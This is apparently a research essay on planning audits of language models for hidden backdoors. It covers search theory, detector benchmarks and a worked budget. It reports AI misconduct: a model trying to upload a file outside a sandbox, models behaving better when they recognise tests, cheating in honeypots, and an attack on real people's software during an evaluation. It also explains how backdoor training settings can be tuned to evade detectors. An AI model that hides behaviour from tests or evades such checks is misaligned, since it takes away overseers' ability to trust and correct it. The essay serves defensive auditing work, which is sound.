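Repeated trials are more useful once the auditor has a lead. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere described such a lead in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Cohere had asked one of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models, running in Cohere's closed sandbox, only to write a rule for catching malware downloads. The model stated in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but immediately afterwards tried to send a file to cloud storage in Beijing. The file was a placeholder test string, and the sandbox blocked the upload. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), Cohere put the rate of such behaviour at fewer than one call in 100,000, and a clean re-run of the same prompt produced a normal rule.

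At that rate, rerunning the task from the start 64 times would have had less than a 0.1% chance of producing another upload. A 95% chance would have required about 300,000 runs. The security company Check Point instead replayed the moment of the upload 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Each replay started partway through the recorded command, just before the destination, and let the model complete it (Wes, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, 2026). Across the replays, the model named 52 different hosts, some of them invalid.

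The 64 replays produced 52 different hosts, so no single host can have come up more than 13 times. This is good evidence against a rule that reliably sends data to one server in that context. In another experiment, Check Point swapped the order of two file-transfer tools in an earlier command, which changed how often the model later used one of them for a network request. This suggests that incidental wording affected the behaviour, although a backdoor could also be sensitive to wording.

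The replays can't show how often the model decides to upload something, because they start after it has begun to use a tool, as Check Point acknowledged. Wes concludes that the evidence supports a finding of unsafe action but doesn't prove a backdoor, and recommends withholding broad autonomy from the model in the meantime. Check Point, which sells AI security products, and Cohere, which sells models that compete with Alibaba's, also have commercial interests in the result. The lesson for auditors is to decide what the repeats should test before choosing where they start. Sixty-four runs were enough to test for a fixed destination, but far too few to estimate the rate of a rare decision.

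### Hunting for a planted behaviour

Auditing exercises test how well people or AI agents can find a behaviour that researchers have hidden. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise two from 2025. In Anthropic's exercise, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward system. In the other, auditors looked for models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability, but could not identify them by prompting alone.

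*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a game in which one team trains two similar models, only one of them on harmful data, and an auditing team tries to identify the compromised model. When given hints, the auditors identified the compromised image classifier every time, using attacks that searched for misleading inputs. Their methods worked on language models only when they had some hint about the harmful data.

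Exercises with human teams are hard to repeat, because the auditors can't take part again once they know the answer. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

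The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can write up to 25,000 tokens while it investigates, excluding tool output. It then makes ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if any of them is right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often it succeeded with ordinary chat alone and with one additional tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
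| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Basic prompting tools, used by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Automated prefilling (choosing the start of the model's reply) | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling (having the model write the user's message) | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion (having the model continue raw text) | 58.0% |

The three automated tools use a second AI model to write many different prompts, and they return all the results. Giving the agent the same techniques without the second model made no difference, partly because the agent often ignored them. It did not try text completion in two thirds of the runs where that technique was available.

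Some tools made the agent perform worse by giving it false leads. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to misconduct it hadn't been trained for, and the agent then investigated the admission. With Petri's summaries, the agent tested the model about a third as often as without them, and in half of those runs it used the tests to follow up ideas from Petri. It found a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. An auditor who adds a tool should therefore reserve some of the budget for independent exploration.

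How the models were trained also made a large difference to the agent's success. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51% of attempts with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and been trained less strongly against confessing. It succeeded on 22% with the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly against confessing. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity helped with the easiest group but lowered success on average when the training against confession was stronger.

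When the agent kept missing a behaviour, switching tools could help much more than trying again. In the easiest group, the agent found hidden scepticism about AI regulation through ordinary chat in one of 16 runs. At that rate, another 16 runs would have about a 64% chance of finding it. A single run with activation oracles, which describe a model's internal activity in words, had an 88% chance.

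In the behaviour most like a backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through chat, but automated user sampling revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. When the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent could then test how the model treated them. Microsoft's scanner relies on a similar leak, but the agent didn't need the trigger to be a fixed phrase.

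The 22% success rate is close to the running example's detection probability of 0.2, but the test conditions and scoring favoured the auditor. Many of the planted behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, without any trigger. An audit can also count as successful with nine wrong guesses, which someone has to check. Every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent knew it was looking for one, so the results give no false-alarm rate. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the narrow training they used may leave clearer traces than more gradual development would.

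### When the model is the hider

If a deceptive model misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it, a recognisable test removes the trigger. Let w be the chance that the model both recognises a test and hides its behaviour as a result. The detection probability of a pass then falls from q to

q(1 − w).

The 3/n bound weakens in the same way. If w is 80%, only about 60 of 300 clean trials show how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the auditor usually can't tell which 60. With 60 trials instead of 300, the bound rises from 1% to 5%.

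Models can often recognise tests without saying so. In AISI's tests, cited in *Evaluation Awareness* by the think tank IAPS, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed any awareness of being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Apollo Research also tested Opus 4.6 and saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary work. But the model voiced so much suspicion of being tested that Apollo doubted how much its tests could show, according to a system card passage quoted in *igor ivanov's shortform*.

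Later measurements examine the model's internal workings as well as its output. In Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores it. In 43% of transcripts, the score indicated that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little idea of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. A model that is more careful during a test could receive the same score as one that hides a dangerous habit.

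In December 2026, AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI agents were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. These monitors read an agent's actions and often its written reasoning. Auditors also rely on that reasoning to notice when a model suspects a test.

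### Recognition isn't always concealment

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Naming the right objective and naming the wrong one moved the results in opposite directions.

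A smaller experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 found behaviour closer to concealment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a test that gives the model a tempting chance to cheat. Adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line cut it only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 cheated very little on most of the author's other honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. The author calls the work tentative and compared results with and without the line in only one environment.

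These two results may be compatible. The line in the honeypot mentioned behaviour, so it revealed something about the objective as well as the test. If that explains the difference, auditors should worry less about a model recognising a test than about it inferring what they are looking for. But the two experiments used different companies' models, so the difference could have other causes.

Experiments that change a model's awareness of being evaluated provide more direct evidence. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. A clean test result can therefore overstate how safe a model is. But none of these measurements involved a planted backdoor, so an auditor can't use them to calculate w.

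Bad behaviour in a test is much easier to interpret than good behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during an AISI test in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By contrast, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotaged safety research, but UK AISI could not rule out that awareness of the test had affected the result.

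### What a lower detection probability does to the guarantee

Suppose that recognition halves the detection probability of a pass over the behaviours, from 0.2 to 0.1. The old mixture then finds a backdoor there only 45% of the time. If the auditor notices and equalises the chance of a miss again, the average numbers of passes become

weights: 1 + (0.5 − m)/0.25

inputs: 1 + (0.6 − m)/0.24

behaviours: 7 + (0.4783 − m)/0.0478.

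Setting the total number of passes to ten gives a miss probability of m ≈ 0.464, so guaranteed detection falls from 0.714 to 0.536. The behaviours now need 7.3 passes instead of 5.6, which leaves only 2.7 for the weights and inputs together. If the model recognised and evaded 80% of tests, each pass on the behaviours would have a detection probability of 0.04, and guaranteed detection would fall to about 0.30.

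This calculation assumes that each test has a separate chance of fooling the model. The auditor's scenarios may instead share a feature that gives all of them away, such as the same style of writing or the same fake company. Suppose there is a one-half chance that the model recognises every scenario in the audit and a one-half chance that it recognises none. The first pass still has a 0.1 chance of finding a backdoor in the behaviours, but k passes now find it with probability

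0.5(1 − 0.8^k).

The guarantee can't exceed one half, however many passes the auditor makes. With ten passes in total, the best guarantee is about 0.42. Varying who writes the scenarios and how they look would reduce this risk, even if each scenario stayed just as easy to recognise.

The auditor can also spend part of the budget on more realistic tests. UK AISI has built a tool on top of Petri that simulates realistic deployment environments for this purpose. In the running example, restoring the detection probability from 0.1 to 0.2 would let the auditor reach the same 0.536 guarantee with about 6.2 passes instead of ten. The auditor could then use the budget for up to 3.8 passes to prepare better scenarios, provided they restore the original detection probability.

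## Where the search models fit the evidence and where they fail

The plans in the running example assume that the auditor knows every detection probability, that a failed pass doesn't change the next one's chances, and that the backdoor is in exactly one of the listed places. They also assume that enough effort in the right place would eventually find it. In practice, an auditor has to take the detection probabilities from benchmarks of backdoors that researchers planted. All of these assumptions fail to some extent, but most of the failures distort the detection probability an auditor reports more than they change how the auditor should divide the budget.

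### Training settings change the detection probability

The ranking rule for known odds and the division against an informed hider both use q, the detection probability of one pass. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) showed that a hider can easily change q. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model that they trained to classify either film reviews or hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual grammatical structure. Their three detectors were PICCOLO and DBS, which work backward from the model to a trigger, and a classifier that uses statistics of the weights.

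The default version poisoned 3% of the training examples and stopped training once the trigger worked 70% of the time. A conservative version used 0.5% poisoned examples and half the learning rate, with the same stopping rule. An aggressive version used five times the default learning rate and went through the training data 200 times. Both versions were harder to detect than the default in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. In the most extreme case, the weight classifier's detection rate on the hate speech task fell from 100% to 0%.

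Yan, Mo and colleagues examined one backdoor to see why. The search minimises a score, and after conservative training the true trigger scored about 5.0, compared with 0.6 by default, so a detector could find the trigger and still reject it. After aggressive training, the model responded only to the exact trigger, so nearby candidates could not guide the search towards it. The weights had also moved far from those of the models the classifier was trained on.

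The experiment covers one small model and two tasks, but TrojAI's evaluators found similar fragility. They tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds, and several that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors work fairly well on new model designs and datasets but are extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. A detector's own settings matter too. When the evaluators varied one setting of an object-detection scanner across its recommended range, about 10% of roughly 15,000 verdicts were wrong, and no particular range of values accounted for the errors.

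A hider can also accept a weaker backdoor. On question-answering models, TrojAI's detectors did almost as well when the trigger worked less often, with a median fall in AUC of under 0.05. On large language models, the four best detectors perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst did no better than chance. The perfect scores therefore didn't hold for weaker backdoors, though 12 models are too few to measure the loss precisely.

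If a hider can use such methods to halve q in whichever place they choose, and the auditor can divide passes freely, guaranteed detection falls from 0.719 to 0.436. The best division between weights, inputs and behaviours barely changes, from 18%, 25% and 57% to 20%, 26% and 54%. An auditor who kept the old division would still guarantee 0.409. So when all the detection probabilities are too high by a similar factor, the plan is still nearly right, but the guaranteed detection calculated for it is much too high. The plan is further off when the error is in only one place, for example because a model recognises behavioural tests.

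Using different detectors helps because they have different weaknesses. Aggressive training was better at evading DBS and the weight classifier, while conservative training was better at evading PICCOLO. If a hider can evade either of two equally good detectors but not both, running both preserves the full detection probability of the one that still works. Choosing one at random after the hider has committed preserves half of it, so randomising is the better choice only when the budget doesn't cover both.

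Verification still works, but a weak backdoor takes longer to confirm. If a trigger works 10% of the time, the auditor needs 29 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the target behaviour at least once.

### When a second pass repeats the first one's mistake

The chance of missing a backdoor falls to r^m after m passes only if each pass has a fresh chance of finding it. Suppose instead that half of the backdoors in the inputs are invisible to a particular scanner, and that each pass finds the others with probability 0.8. The first pass still has a 0.4 chance of finding a backdoor there, as in the running example, but k passes find it with probability

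0.5(1 − 0.2^k).

The last column of the table alternates this scanner with a second one that has the same detection probability but an unrelated blind spot.

| Passes over the inputs | Independent passes | One scanner | Two scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.480 | 0.640 |
| 4 | 0.870 | 0.499 | 0.730 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

With one scanner, passes three through ten add only two percentage points to the chance of detection. If the first two passes miss a backdoor in the inputs, there is a 96% chance that the scanner can't detect it at all.

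If the searches of all three places had blind spots of this size, with the same first-pass probabilities as before, the guaranteed probability of detection would be about 0.40 after five passes and 0.48 after ten, compared with 0.463 and 0.714 for independent passes. The guarantee could never exceed one half, and randomizing the order of the passes wouldn't help.

Repeated scans can find less than an assumption of independence predicts even when the scanner has no complete blind spot, as the earlier example of fixed phrases and subtler triggers showed. The experiments on training settings suggest that detection probabilities also vary widely with how the hider trained the backdoor. An auditor who tests a scanner once on each benchmark model and then assumes that repeated scans are independent will therefore overestimate how much they help.

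The ranking rule still works if the auditor lowers q after each failure. In the one-scanner example, q should fall from 0.4 on the first pass to 0.13 on the second, which will often make a different method the next choice. The auditor therefore has more reason to diversify than in the original model, where repeating a good method was often best.

### What detector ensembles show about shared blind spots

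A second scanner adds nothing if it misses the same backdoors as the first. TrojAI's evaluators compared many detectors' scores on the same models. In each of nine rounds, the average correlation between pairs of detectors was between 0.68 and 0.87.

Accurate detectors agree whenever both are right, so these correlations don't directly measure how often detectors miss the same backdoors. If half of the models are backdoored, two detectors that are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors have a correlation of 0.64. Many of the pairs were also successive versions of one team's detector. The correlations are still high enough that independence is a poor assumption.

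A better test is whether combining detectors improves the verdict. The evaluators trained two kinds of combined detector on the individual detectors' outputs and scored them by cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors most heavily. Lower scores are better, and answering "50%" for every model scores 0.69. On the models behind the public leaderboard, one of the combinations came first in all nine rounds. On held-out models, a combination beat the best single detector in only five of the nine rounds, and in one round a combination scored 0.70, slightly worse than always answering "50%". Reese and colleagues suspect that the combinations had overfitted and amplified errors the detectors shared.

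Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, worked better in a separate analysis of two rounds. The table gives cross-entropy on held-out models.

| Detectors combined | Round 3, images | Round 6, text |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors | 0.148 (17 detectors) | 0.203 (7 detectors) |
| A selection from several teams | 0.149 (5 detectors) | 0.218 (4 detectors) |
| The best single team's detectors | 0.233 | 0.280 |

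In round 3, the 12 detectors left out of the selection would have added almost nothing, while a combination limited to one team's detectors did much worse. This supports spending a budget on a few methods with different origins rather than on every available scanner or several versions of the same one.

The forests learned how to weigh the detectors from hundreds of labelled models. An auditor with a single suspect model is unlikely to have that data, but can instead follow up every lead that any method produces. With three methods that each have an independent 5% false-alarm rate, about 14% of clean models would trigger at least one false alarm. An auditor who uses several methods therefore needs a reliable way to check leads.

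### One backdoor in several places, or in none of them

The running example assumes that only passes over a place can find a backdoor there. This is too pessimistic, because one backdoor can leave traces in the weights, inputs and behaviours at once. Hughes and colleagues found that attack behaviours and model weights were linked, and *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that backdoors leave different traces in internal activity from ordinary bad behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues built evasions that each defeated one kind of comparison but barely affected another.

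If each pass over the weights also has a 0.1 chance of catching a backdoor hidden in the inputs or the behaviours, the guaranteed chance of detection rises from 0.719 to 0.765, and the best plan moves about a quarter of a pass to the weights. These figures assume that passes can be divided freely. The overlap also makes verification easier, because an auditor who recovers a trigger word from the weights can test it by typing it into the model.

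The opposite problem is a backdoor of a kind that isn't on the list. TrojAI began with image classifiers that mislabelled pictures. Reese and colleagues say the threats now include some that were unforeseen when the programme began, such as targeted jailbreaks and insecure code. They also describe backdoors built into a model's architecture, the structure that determines how its weights are used. An auditor who compares only the weights in two files could miss such a backdoor.

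If 10% of backdoors are of an unlisted kind, the plan for known odds finds 68.6% of all backdoors instead of 76.2%. The guarantee against an informed hider drops to zero if the hider can use a place the auditor never searches, and randomising among the listed places doesn't prevent this. An auditor can reserve some effort for open-ended exploration but has no reliable value of q for it, so the auditor should state which kinds of backdoor any guarantee covers.

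### When detection is possible at all

Search theory usually assumes that more effort in the right place eventually finds the target. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can detect a backdoor at all. They study a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a normal function and a distribution of inputs.
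2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the normal function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

The defender can see the whole function and would win half the time by guessing. Both functions must come from the same agreed class, such as decision trees below a certain size.

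Defence is possible because the trigger is drawn at random. Suppose the class contains every function that returns yes on exactly one input. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, the normal function could return yes only on the trigger, and the backdoored one only on some other random input. In either case, the defender would see a function that returns yes on one random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

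The success of a defender with unlimited computing power depends on ε and the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of error is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to the one-half that guessing gives. They show that it is at most about 15 times that product. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, this bound is 1.5%. With a VC dimension of a billion, the backdoor could change no more than one answer in a trillion for the same bound to hold.

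The defender in the proof takes a small random sample of the suspect function's answers, learns a new function from it, and uses that function to predict the answer for the input being checked. A small sample probably contains none of the altered answers, so the prediction usually matches the normal function. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer. TrojAI had success with a related method for auditors who have few example models. The method trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect and looks for statistical discrepancies.

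Limited computing power makes defence harder. If a defender can efficiently learn the functions in a class from examples, they can also efficiently defend it. Some classes, such as decision trees, are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If every combination of input features is equally likely, a rule that affects very few inputs must lie at the end of a long path, so the defender only has to count the questions on an input's path. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than 0.1% of ordinary inputs reach an endpoint 20 or more questions deep, so an input that does is suspicious. For functions complex enough that their workings can be concealed, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

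These results concern a defender who already has an input to judge. Christiano and colleagues chose this setting because earlier work had shown that some backdoors are undetectable when the defender must judge a whole model without being given an input. Their positive results therefore apply more directly to checking leads or monitoring a model in use than to searching for a trigger. Even for those uses, the results assume that the trigger is drawn at random, while most real hiders can choose their own.

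Diversifying and randomising audits can't find a backdoor that no affordable method can detect, because q, the probability of detection, is zero for all of those methods. The search models still make sense for backdoors that an auditor can detect, and nothing in the theory shows that ordinary data poisoning produces undetectable ones. But a clean audit can't rule out a hider with the skill to build an undetectable backdoor. Against that hider, spending money on establishing where the model came from is likely to help more than another audit.

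### How well benchmarks represent real backdoors

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. They include methods for detecting backdoors, removing them and cleaning training data, and most were for images. Over 73% were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are collections of tiny, simple images, and only about 20% on the much harder ImageNet. The five most often used attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. Only nine papers reported how stealthy the attacks were.

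The review's introduction says that researchers almost never test defences against an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it, but by the review's own count about 58% of papers do. The remaining papers, roughly two in five, provide no evidence about the informed hider on whom the guarantee of 0.714 depends.

Abad and colleagues also ran over 3,000 experiments on 16 defences. Results depended heavily on the dataset and the type of model. On ImageNet, only one defence, Metasift, stopped the attacks while keeping the model accurate. Metasift works on the data before training, so an auditor who has only the finished model can't use it. A defence that did well on a hard test could still fail an easy one. One defence left BadNets, among the oldest and simplest attacks, working 93.8% of the time.

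Papers on backdoor defences also leave out numbers an auditor needs to work out how much of the audit budget a pass will use. Abad and colleagues found that papers rarely report running time, and that most don't discuss what a defence does when the model is clean. An auditor often has to measure running time and the rate of false leads before ranking methods by return per unit of budget.

Even a large and varied benchmark measures average detection over the backdoors its builders chose. That average suits an audit with known odds if the mix of backdoors is realistic, but an informed hider will look for the backdoor with the lowest detection probability. Yan, Mo and colleagues point out that benchmark builders choose training settings that make backdoors effective and quick to train, whereas an attacker trains a model only once and can put stealth first. An auditor could get more useful estimates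 by planting backdoors in copies of a similar model under a wide range of training settings, then planning around the lower detection rates.

There is good evidence for using a variety of detection methods, because methods that excel on one dataset or type of backdoor often fail on another. Choosing the audit plan at random has a sound mathematical basis but almost no direct evidence, because no published benchmark appears to include a hider who knows how likely each plan is but not which one the auditor will draw. Verification depends least on benchmarks, because the auditor can test a suspected trigger on the suspect model itself.

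## A worked division of one audit budget

Suppose a company wants to use an open-weight language model that another firm has fine-tuned. The company gives an auditor 1,000 GPU-hours and ten working days to look for a backdoor. A pass takes half a day and 80 GPU-hours. The auditor sets aside ten passes for searching and the equivalent of two more for checking leads, which together use six days and 960 GPU-hours. As in the running example, the detection probability is 0.5 for a pass over the weights, 0.4 for the inputs and 0.2 for the behaviours.

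| Step | Effort | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the decision, feared behaviours, access and stopping rule | 1 day | Judgement |
| Check the origin of the weights | 1 day, 40 GPU-hours | Conclusive for an exact copy, otherwise judgement |
| Make a minimum number of passes over every place | 8 passes | Theorem |
| Draw the remaining passes at random and keep the draw secret | 2 passes | Theorem |
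| Use a different method for each pass | – | Experiment |
| Check leads, with a cap on each | 2 passes' worth | Judgement |
| Move some effort as results arrive | – | Experiment, mostly on image classifiers |
| Stop by the agreed rule and report | 2 days | Judgement |

The steps based on a theorem also depend on the detection probabilities, which come from experiments or judgement.

### Before the first pass

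The auditor starts with the decision the audit has to inform. Here the company will either use the model or reject it, so one confirmed backdoor is enough to reject it. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's AI evaluation institute similarly advises evaluators with limited resources to work out which results would change the next step, begin with light tests, and go deeper where those find something.

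The next step is to list the feared behaviours, such as leaking files or writing insecure code. The list should be short. *CART* (2026), which describes an automated search for prompts that make a model misbehave, warns that having many categories can spread a fixed budget too thinly for reliable estimates. If the budget allows five or six passes in total, dividing them among 20 categories would give each little more than a quarter of a pass.

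The auditor also records the available access (here the full weights and a reference model) and writes the plan before seeing any results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, supports registering the questions and success criteria in advance, but also letting auditors adjust their scope if they find something unexpected. The plan should therefore state which parts of the budget the auditor can reallocate.

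On the second day, the auditor checks where the weights came from. A checksum shows whether the files match the developer's. Zeng and colleagues also recommend signed manifests, which record a model's origin, earlier versions and fine-tuning, and let a recipient detect changes made after signing. A valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe, because the signer could have planted the backdoor. If the files exactly matched a release that the company already trusted, the auditor could stop here. This model is a fine-tune, so the auditor keeps searching.

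### Eight fixed passes and two random ones

The best mixture against an informed hider draws one of three plans at random. All three share eight passes, with one over the weights, two over the inputs and five over the behaviours. Each plan then adds two of the three candidate passes in the table below. The plan drawn omits the extra pass over the weights with probability 0.145, the one over the inputs with probability 0.488, and the one over the behaviours with probability 0.367.

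| Place | Fixed passes | Candidate for an extra pass | Chance of including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Comparison with the reference model | Search for edited neurons | 0.855 |
| Inputs | Microsoft's scanner, then BAIT | Look-up of single tokens | 0.512 |
| Behaviours | Five sets of scenarios from different writers | A sixth set | 0.633 |

The comparison with the reference model comes first because it may need only a fraction of a pass, and any remainder goes into the reserve for leads. The plan uses different methods because running the same scanner twice mostly repeats its mistakes. The choice of these particular methods is a judgement, since no experiment has established that their blind spots are independent.

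The auditor should also choose at random, within each pass, which layers to compare, which tokens to look up and which scenarios to run, and should make all these random choices after receiving a fixed copy of the model. If someone outside the team holds a sealed record of the choices, the auditor can later prove that they didn't pick the passes to suit a result.

### Checking leads and moving effort

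Each lead gets at most half a pass, so the reserve covers at least four leads. The auditor reports any lead that reaches the cap as unresolved. If a candidate trigger scored highest among thousands, its high score is probably partly luck, so the auditor has to test it on new prompts and compare it with harmless strings of similar length.

The number of prompts can vary between leads. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or have settled. Across nine test settings, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs and reached equivalent overall conclusions. This kind of rule suits measuring a candidate's attack success rate but not searching for candidates, because precise results on prompts without the trigger don't rule out a backdoor. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that optstop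 requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, but more data from prompts without the trigger still wouldn't rule one out.

As results arrive, the auditor can reassign the reserve and the two extra passes but not the eight fixed ones. For example, if the comparison of weights suggests a trigger word, an extra pass could go to finding the rest of the phrase. A hider could exploit this by planting decoys that draw both extra passes away from the backdoor. The fixed passes alone would still find a backdoor with probability 0.5 in the weights, 0.64 in the inputs and 0.67 in the behaviours. Decoys could therefore lower the guaranteed chance of detection from 0.714 to 0.5, but no further. That risk seems worth taking only when the lead is strong.

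### When to stop

The audit ends when the auditor confirms a backdoor, or when all ten passes are complete and every lead is either cleared or unresolved. If the last pass turns up a lead, the auditor checks it up to the cap and then stops.

An auditor who finds nothing should still complete all ten passes, because the guarantee assumes them. If AI agents run the passes, the auditor should set the minimum in the software that runs the agents, since an instruction may not be enough. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gave an agent 15 turns to investigate models with planted biases and encouraged it to use most or all of them. With ordinary chat alone, the agent used 3.4 turns on average and never all 15. It used the most turns on the bias it identified least well, so it did respond to difficulty, though without much success.

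If a release date might cut the audit short, the auditor should instead follow the random order that Lin and Singham proved best for every deadline. This order still guarantees 0.463 after five passes.

### Three audits that need a different division

The table shows how the average division changes when one condition of the audit is worse than in the original plan. Checking is measured in passes.

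| Case | Weights | Inputs | Behaviours | Checking | Guaranteed detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1.86 | 2.51 | 5.63 | 2.00 | 0.714 |
| No reference model | 4.09 | 1.82 | 4.09 | 2.00 | 0.598 |
| Model recognises tests | 1.14 | 1.57 | 7.29 | 2.00 | 0.536 |
| Many accidental decoys | 1.54 | 1.98 | 4.54 | 3.95 | 0.634 |

Suppose that without a reference model, a pass over the weights finds a backdoor there with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5. The original plan would find a backdoor there 34% of the time. The new division includes about four passes over the weights, which is realistic only if the auditor has four methods that tend to miss different backdoors. One could be the method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which trains a limited number of the model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers.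 In controlled settings, this revealed hidden behaviours without the trigger, though the paper leaves comparison with other auditing methods to future work.

The auditor may do better to obtain a reference model, either from the developer or by training a clean model to imitate the suspect. With a good reference model, 7.3 passes would give the same 0.598 guarantee, so the auditor could use up to 2.7 passes to obtain one without weakening the guarantee.

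If the model recognises enough tests to halve the chance of detecting a behaviour, the auditor should write more varied and realistic scenarios before running more of the old ones.

In the case with many decoys, each pass over the inputs turns up four false leads, and each lead takes the full half-pass to rule out. Checking the leads from a single pass therefore uses up the whole reserve. Searching and checking must then share the same 12 units of effort, with about eight for searching and four for checking. The inputs get fewer passes but take almost half of the total effort once checking is included. A quick second test would help here.

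### What a clean result is worth

Any prior is a judgement, but with one of 5% and a detection probability of 0.714, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor to

0.05 × 0.286 / (1 − 0.05 × 0.714) ≈ 1.5%.

In the three harder audits, the same result leaves a chance of 2.1% when there is no reference model, 2.4% when the model recognises tests and 1.9% when there are many decoys.

These figures assume that the methods can detect every kind of backdoor the model might have. If half of all backdoors are invisible to every method, the detection probability falls to 0.357 and the remaining chance of a backdoor rises to about 3.3%. Doubling the audit to 20 passes would lower that chance from 1.5% to 0.4% if every backdoor were detectable, but only from 3.3% to 2.8% if half were not.

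At that point, the company would probably gain more by limiting what a backdoor could do. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft's advice includes giving AI agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolated sandboxes, restricting outbound network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. These measures can reduce the harm from a backdoor that no audit would have found.

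### What an alarm is worth

Let f be the share of clean models that the audit wrongly flags. With p for the prior and d for the detection probability, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the false-positive rate f is 9.7%, as Zeng and colleagues measured for their best combined detector. With a 5% prior and a detection probability of 0.714, only 28% of flagged models have a backdoor. If checking the leads clears nine in ten false alarms and dismisses no real backdoors, 79% of the models still flagged have one. An audit therefore needs the reserve of two passes if its alarms could lead a company to reject a model.

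An audit that ends without a verdict also has value. Zeng and colleagues gave two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, up to two hours to inspect each suspect model without a reference. The suspects were 114 models with edited neurons and 103 clean ones. The last column of the table applies a 5% prior to the results.

| AI auditor and verdict | Edited models | Clean models | Chance of an edit after this verdict |
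|---|---|---|---|
| Astra: edited | 73% | 1% | 80% |
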